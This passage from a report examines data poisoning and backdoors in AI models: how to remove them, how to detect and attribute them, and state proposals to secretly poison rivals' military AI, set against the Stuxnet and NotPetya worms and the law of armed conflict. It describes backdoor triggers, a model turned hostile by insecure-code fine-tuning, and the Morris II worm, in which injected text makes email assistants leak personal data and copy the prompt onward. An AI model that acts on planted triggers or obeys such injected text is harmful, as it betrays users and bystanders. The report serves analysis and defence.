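Without such slices, the surest remedy is to retrain the whole model on data without the poison. Unlearning adjusts the existing weights to approximate that result, which takes less computation but can leave some of the poisoned behaviour in place. Neither approach necessarily requires finding every poisoned example. If 250 poisoned documents plant a backdoor but 100 don't, removing 150 could be enough. In the Tiny ImageNet test, the attack mostly failed after SAGE removed only half the poison.

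If the developer doesn't know what to unlearn, they can't rely on ordinary safety training instead, because some backdoors survive it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that in the 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, training on deliberately difficult prompts made backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a more specialised training method improved removal in the models tested, without needing to know the trigger. The method searches for disturbances to a model's internal activity that cause bad behaviour, then trains the model to resist them.

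Developers may also be able to switch off a backdoor inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the language change. Switching off other features suppressed the change. A developer who removes the features that best detect the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

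Cleaning one model also doesn't clean its copies or the models that other people have built from it.

### Does spread give poison away?

One might expect poison that spreads to be easier to find, because more people come across it. This is clearly true if the poison changes many ordinary answers. If a share p of answers contains something visibly wrong, the chance that a person reading n random answers sees at least one is:

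chance of seeing it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If poison affects half of a model's answers, someone who reads ten is almost certain to see an affected one. If it affects one answer in 1,000, someone who reads 1,000 has a 63% chance of seeing one. Poison activated by a secret trigger could escape any number of these checks if the trigger never appears in ordinary prompts. Standard accuracy tests are no better at finding narrow attacks, because such attacks barely change the overall score.

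Spillover from the trigger also helps defenders, because a scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often set off the backdoor, and in one small model a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also activated the backdoor. *TokenScanner* (2026) found that in add-ons for image generators, words close to the trigger usually did the same. In ToxScreen, some backdoored models also became easier to talk into harmful answers without the trigger, which could warn a developer that something was wrong.

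But poison can spread without becoming easier to see. In the attacks on outlier tests, adding more copies of a poisoned example made each copy look more normal. A model's mild preference for one printer brand could affect millions of answers without any user noticing. Subliminal traits can pass between models through text that looks normal to readers.

Spread across models affects detection differently from spread across answers. If a dozen models learn the same secret backdoor from a public dataset, their users still see nothing unusual. The backdoor might even become harder to find by comparing models, because the comparison model could have it too. Defenders gain an advantage once somebody discovers the backdoor and publishes its trigger. The owner of every other model can then test for it in minutes, and a few confirmed examples can help other developers find the rest of the poison in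 their data.

### Who planted it, and for whom

Finding poison rarely identifies the person who planted it. A recovered trigger shows what sets off the behaviour, but anyone could have chosen it. Text from a web page may have passed through several sites before a crawler collected it, and a poisoned comment may be traceable only to a throwaway account. An attacker can also copy another group's style or reuse its material.

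A trigger found in a model may not come from an attacker. The model trained on recipes learned to give hostile answers about fishing trips although nobody had planted that trigger. Companies also sometimes add secret triggers to their own models as fingerprints, to recognise stolen copies. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner may miss these fingerprints. A scanner that did find one would need other evidence to tell it from an attack.

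The intended victim is just as hard to identify. The first company to discover the poison may have found it because it has the best scanner, not because it was the target. If the poison came from a public archive, every developer who used that archive is a possible target, and so is anyone who uses their models. The planted behaviour can narrow down the possible targets, for instance if it favours one politician or disrupts one company's product, but it may also be a decoy.

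Better evidence comes from outside the model. Records of who paid for a lapsed domain, server logs or a contractor's account history could link the poison to a person. A server log showing that a site sent altered pictures to only one company's crawler would be strong evidence that the company was the intended target. Poison in data that only one developer collects would also suggest a target, although someone might have planted it there only because they could reach that data.

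## Proposals to poison a rival state's AI, compared with computer worms

Because it is hard to prove who planted poison and whom it was meant for, a government could use poisoning to weaken a rival without starting an open conflict. Two publications from 2025 discuss this. One recommends that the United States secretly poison the AI of foreign militaries, and the other lists poisoning among the ways states could sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. Both also give reasons to think an attacker could confine the damage.

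### Covert action against military AI

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, makes the more direct proposal in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). Under US law, covert action is an operation to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the government hides its role. It requires a formal decision by the president and notice to Congress. Conti argues that data poisoning fits this definition and that intelligence agencies could do it in peacetime, before the rival's system reaches a battlefield.

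In his main example, a rival's drones learn to misidentify American military vehicles. He thinks an engineer on the rival's side who secretly works for the United States would have the best chance of success. Agents in a foreign laboratory, university or military contractor could also plant poison. To show that such access is possible, he cites Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, which says that over 90% of Chinese students who come to the United States for a doctorate in AI stay after graduating. This is weak evidence, because people who stay in the United States don't work in Chinese military laboratories.

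Conti says the poison would make errors more likely, especially if the army also uses camouflage and decoys, but he rejects the claim that it would "ensure misidentification". Part of the benefit would come from doubt, since commanders who distrust their targeting software may go back to slower human judgement.

He argues that the attacker can confine the effects by poisoning a system with a military purpose, such as a surveillance model that identifies military vehicles, and avoiding systems that support civilian infrastructure. The attacker can also use a trigger that occurs only in clearly defined military situations. Experiments partly support this, since most backdoored models behave normally on ordinary inputs. But models often learn a broader trigger than the attacker intended. For example, references to the United States partly set off a backdoor meant to respond to references to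 Ronald Reagan.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a different target, the first project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that rivals would disable such a project before it was finished, because a state that kept control of the AI could dominate them, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger. It also argues that the expectation of sabotage should discourage states from racing ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

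Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. Data poisoning is a form of covert sabotage. An insider could tamper with the training data, or hackers could quietly degrade the training process, so that the finished AI performs poorly. They compare this to Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the results of training are hard to predict even without sabotage, so a developer might attribute a bad result to chance.

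"Superintelligence Strategy" presents MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) as a description of existing relations between states, but it also suggests that states improve their cyberattacks, including poisoning, so that they don't have to bomb data centres. To limit the damage, states would use inspections to help distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. That distinction can reasonably guide the choice of which building to attack, but it doesn't help when a dangerous project and a consumer service train on the same poisoned data.

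Poison is also a poor tool for making an AI "lackluster", as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, because the damage from such an indiscriminate attack depends on the poison's share of the data, and 1% of an 11-trillion-token training set is 110 billion tokens. An insider who can get that much text past a developer could probably do more harm by altering the training software. Targeted poison in the fine-tuning data would take far fewer examples, but it could backfire. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile on unrelated subjects, and a hostile AI from a superintelligence project is one of the outcomes MAIM is supposed to prevent.

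Hidden poison is also hard to use as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, but a covert operation works only while the victim doesn't know about it. A state could advertise its general ability to poison data and conceal particular attacks, as it does with other cyberweapons. But then the rival couldn't tell how much poison its systems already contained, or what it would have to do to be left alone.

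*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also questions whether the scheme would work. States would have to be able to see and sabotage each other's projects, and it is hard to predict whether they still could if training no longer needed many thousands of advanced chips. Security would also have to keep out terrorists and criminals but not rival governments.

### Stuxnet spread widely but did narrow damage

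Two computer worms that states are believed to have built show how differently such a weapon can behave after release.

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially acknowledged it. The security company Symantec monitored the traffic that infected computers sent to the attackers' servers. By late September 2010 it had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, according to its February 2011 analysis, *Stuxnet Dossier*. About 60% were in Iran, which leaves some 40,000 elsewhere. The true total was higher, because the count missed computers that could not reach the servers.

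The worm's payload, the part that did the sabotage, was far more selective. It acted only on a particular type of Siemens industrial controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters had to be made by either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland, and had to be running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. After monitoring them for about 13 days, the payload raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz, and in a later cycle it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz, hiding its changes from the operators. On an ordinary office computer, the worm copied itself but had nothing to sabotage.

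Symantec calls Stuxnet's infections beyond its target "collateral damage". Owners of those computers still had to remove the worm, but this was minor compared with the damage the payload could do to a factory. Stuxnet was also built to limit its own spread. A copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three machines, and the worm would not infect a computer whose clock was past 24 June 2012.

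The attackers behind Stuxnet seem to have deliberately given up some control over where later versions of the worm went, presumably for a better chance of reaching the target. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an older version, in circulation by November 2007, that was aimed at valves in the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and spread only through the project files of one Siemens program. The attackers first infected five organisations with the later worm, all with a presence in Iran, and Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to them. The computers that programmed the controllers were probably not connected to the internet, so the worm had to reach them through local networks and USB drives, which also carried it to the organisations' partners.

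### NotPetya started in Ukraine and did damage worldwide

NotPetya looked like ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, but the encryption was irreversible. The White House said in 2018 that the Russian military had launched it as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. The security company ESET (2017) placed it in a series of similar attacks on Ukrainian organisations.

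The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax-preparation program. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* found that they had used stolen credentials to take control of the server that distributed the program's updates. According to CyOTE (2025), a US programme for the security of industrial systems, customers could download the infected update from 22 June 2017, and the worm stayed dormant until 27 June. It then spread by itself through the networks of companies that had installed the update.

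Ukrainian tax software was a fairly good way for NotPetya to reach Ukrainian victims, but multinational companies with offices in Ukraine also have to file tax returns there, and their networks extend to other countries. Unlike Stuxnet, NotPetya did not check for particular equipment, so once inside such a company it also encrypted computers far from Ukraine.

Microsoft (2017) first observed infections in Ukraine, where more than 12,500 machines encountered the worm, and then in another 64 countries, including Russia. According to CyOTE, 75% of the reported infections were in Ukraine, and the total damage was an estimated $10 billion. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) quotes an ESET estimate that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, and puts the Danish shipping company Maersk's losses at $300 million.

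If total damage was $10 billion and 80% of it was in Ukraine, damage elsewhere would have been about $2 billion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the combined losses of three victims, a FedEx subsidiary, a large US drug company and a Pennsylvania hospital group, at nearly $1 billion. The hospital group lost the use of its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week. No court has tested the charges against the six officers, but the harm to the hospitals doesn't depend on who wrote the worm.

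NotPetya's infections were more concentrated in its target country than Stuxnet's, with 75% in Ukraine compared with 60% in Iran, although the two counts used different methods. NotPetya still did far more harm to bystanders. That harm depended on what each worm did to machines outside its target, so the number of models that take in some poison would be an equally poor measure of the harm from a poisoning attack.

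### How poison compares with the two worms

| | Stuxnet | NotPetya | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | By itself, through local networks and USB drives | By itself, through company networks | Normally only when people copy the data or the model |
| Speed | Months | Hours | Months or more, depending on when developers train |
| Check for the target | Exact type of equipment | None beyond the choice of tax software | Sometimes a trigger, which the model learns approximately |
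| Recall | None, but a built-in end date | None | Deleting the data protects later models only |

Unlike a worm, most poison can't copy itself, and the average number of other models that each poisoned model contaminates is usually far below one. Poison also has no effect until someone trains a model on it. NotPetya gave companies almost no time to respond, whereas a developer who hears about a poisoned dataset before the next training run can leave it out.

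Once training is over, poison is harder to remove than either worm. Software companies can fix the security holes that a worm uses and send every customer the same update, but each developer has to retrain or repair its own model. A government that changed its mind couldn't undo the poisoning. A trigger could in principle include an end date, since researchers have built backdoors that respond to the year mentioned in a prompt. But a model has to infer the date from its input, while Stuxnet could read the exact date from the computer's clock.

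The greatest difference for an attacker is that poison may be harder to test. Symantec suspected that the makers of Stuxnet had needed the target's design documents and a replica of its equipment. Someone who poisons a military model might have neither the rest of its training data nor its architecture, and poisoned images that worked on one architecture often failed on another. A worm's makers may also hear about it after the worm destroys machinery, while poison meant for wartime might give no sign of whether it had worked until the war began.

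### Prompts that copy themselves between running systems

The nearest AI equivalent of a worm spreads through messages and doesn't involve training. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, named after a worm that disrupted the early internet in 1988. It attacks email assistants that use a language model to read messages and write replies. An infected message contains text that the model treats as instructions to do something harmful, such as leak personal information, and to repeat the text in the messages it writes. Another assistant that reads one of those messages can then do the same.

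A prompt that copies itself between AI assistants is a form of indirect prompt injection. It can spread as fast as the assistants exchange messages, because nobody has to train a model. Deleting the infected messages and blocking that kind of instruction would stop it.

Morris II was a laboratory demonstration on assistants the researchers controlled. Outside the laboratory, such a prompt would depend on systems that read messages from strangers and can send messages without a person's approval. It would be even harder to aim than NotPetya unless it included an instruction to act only for certain users, and a model might not follow that instruction reliably.

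### How military poison could reach civilians

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for the Israeli think tank the Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) makes the broadest case that poison aimed at one state institution would spread to others. He calls this "one-to-many" risk. Governments increasingly build on public datasets, open models and shared software. Defence and intelligence agencies fine-tune public models for classified work, operators of power and transport systems reuse open-source vision models, and several government departments may use the same text-processing component. An attacker who poisons one of these shared resources can therefore affect a classified system without breaking into a classified network.

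Attackers have reason to poison shared resources because many systems depend on them, but this also makes the attack hard to confine. Suppose a government poisons an open vision model because it expects a rival's army to use it in a drone. A port that uses the same model to track containers and a company that uses it to inspect machine parts also receive the poisoned version. If the poison has no trigger, or has one that sometimes occurs in ordinary life, these bystanders may see errors while the army, which has retrained the model more thoroughly, sees none.

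Hershkovitz describes one poisoned resource reaching "thousands of dependent systems", but his four main cases don't show this happening. The work on Wikipedia and LAION-400M was research that left the public data untouched. The attack on models that recommend doses of the blood thinner warfarin was also research. Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave in 2016, but that affected only one product. Most of the Pravda network's documented effect on chatbots probably came through web search. Systems do depend on shared resources, so his warning is reasonable as a forecast.

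Poisoning could also harm civilians indirectly. Even if a poisoned targeting system stayed within one army, it might cause that army to fire on the wrong people. Conti acknowledges that a misidentification could lead to physical destruction, and that a rival might keep using a faulty system as long as the system still did enough damage. The rival could then blame the United States for the civilian deaths, especially if it discovered the poisoning.

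### How poison could return to the attacker

A government that poisons public data also has companies at home that train on public data. Conti warns that the United States is particularly vulnerable to poisoning because its military and defence-related systems rely on open-source, commercial and foreign datasets. He is writing about attacks by rivals, but his point applies equally to poison that American agencies plant. Poison in a Chinese open model could also return to the United States if an American company built on that model or trained on its answers.

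Hershkovitz uses "self-poisoning" to describe organisations bringing contaminated data or models into their own work by choice. They do this through routine practices such as fine-tuning, so poison can return without either side making an unusual mistake.

Unlike other victims, the attacker knows what to look for. An intelligence agency could keep a list of its poisoned files and triggers and check its own military's models against it. Protecting private companies would be harder, because they would need the list to filter out the poison, and any engineer who saw it could reveal the operation. If the agency kept the list secret, it would knowingly leave domestic companies and allies exposed, and a rival who found a trigger could use it against them.

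Poisoning a rival's AI can also make the attacker's commanders doubt their own. Conti wants a rival's commanders to lose confidence in their AI, and he accepts that poisoning could erode trust in AI systems around the world. The attacker's commanders would know that the rival might have poisoned their systems in return, and they couldn't easily show that it hadn't.

### Reasons to expect less spillover

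Military models often depend on data that nobody else has, such as radar recordings or classified satellite images. Poison planted only in such data would not reach civilian developers unless the military shared the data or a model trained on it. This is the strongest reason to think that a state could confine an attack, and it fits Conti's preference for insiders. However, the attacker would need access to a guarded facility. Planting poison on a web page would be much easier than using a spy, but also much more likely to affect bystanders.

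Triggers can limit the harm even when the poison spreads. Hershkovitz lists several that might occur only in war, including a pattern on military vehicles and a form of radio interference. He gives them as reasons for alarm, because peacetime tests wouldn't find them. But a trigger that is absent in peacetime would also protect a port or a factory that used the poisoned model. A distinctive camouflage pattern could limit harm almost as well as Stuxnet's equipment check, if no civilian image contains anything similar. A political word used as a trigger would give much less protection.

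Later training may also weaken poison before it reaches other systems. The road-sign backdoor became less effective when a new classifier inherited it, and most poison failed to pass into a model's synthetic data. But an attacker can't count on this to protect only bystanders, because the rival's army may also retrain the model. The backdoor could then fade in the military system but survive in a civilian product that was retrained less.

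### The law on indiscriminate attacks

The law of armed conflict restricts weapons that spread through Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military target, or uses a method that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. The legal term is broader than "indiscriminate" poisoning in machine learning, which means only an attempt to make a model worse overall. Poisoning of that kind could be lawful if it degraded a single military model. Planting a precise false claim in everyone's training data might not be lawful, even though the claim itself is narrow.

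The rule of proportionality also prohibits even a well-directed attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts the basic duties of distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Under these rules, where a weapon does harm matters more than where it goes. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the view that entering civilian computers does not by itself make a worm like Stuxnet indiscriminate if it damages only the enemy's equipment. NotPetya is much harder to defend. The White House called it "reckless and indiscriminate", although this was a political statement rather than a court's finding.

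By the same reasoning, poison in a military dataset with a battlefield trigger could pass the test. Poison without a trigger in a public web archive probably could not, because the attacker cannot control which models train on it. A secret trigger in public data is harder to judge. Much would depend on how often similar inputs set off the backdoor in civilian use, which the attacker would have to estimate from tests on other models.

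All of this applies only if planting the poison is an "attack", which the protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary. On the narrow view, changing data is not violent in itself. The *Tallinn Manual* defines a cyberattack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects, and most of the experts who wrote it did not consider data an object. A poisoned model that only fails to detect a tank has much the same effect as camouflage, which is a lawful form of deception.

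The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a broader view, arguing that an operation designed to disable a computer can be an attack even without physical damage, since otherwise the rules would give civilians little protection from the loss of systems they depend on. It is less clear whether this covers a model that still runs but gives wrong answers. But even the narrow definition includes harm that the attacker can foresee. An agency that poisons a targeting system so that it confuses military and civilian vehicles can expect the system to direct weapons at the wrong ones. The narrow view is therefore more convincing when the poison hides a tank than when it makes a bus look like a tank.

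Conti avoids part of this dispute by proposing to act in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict does not apply. He recommends following that law's principles anyway, as a matter of policy. Other rules, such as the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs, still apply in peacetime. A backdoor may sit unused for years before a war triggers it. By then the rival may have sold the model, released it publicly or adapted it for ambulances, so an assessment of civilian harm made when the agency planted the poison may no longer be accurate.
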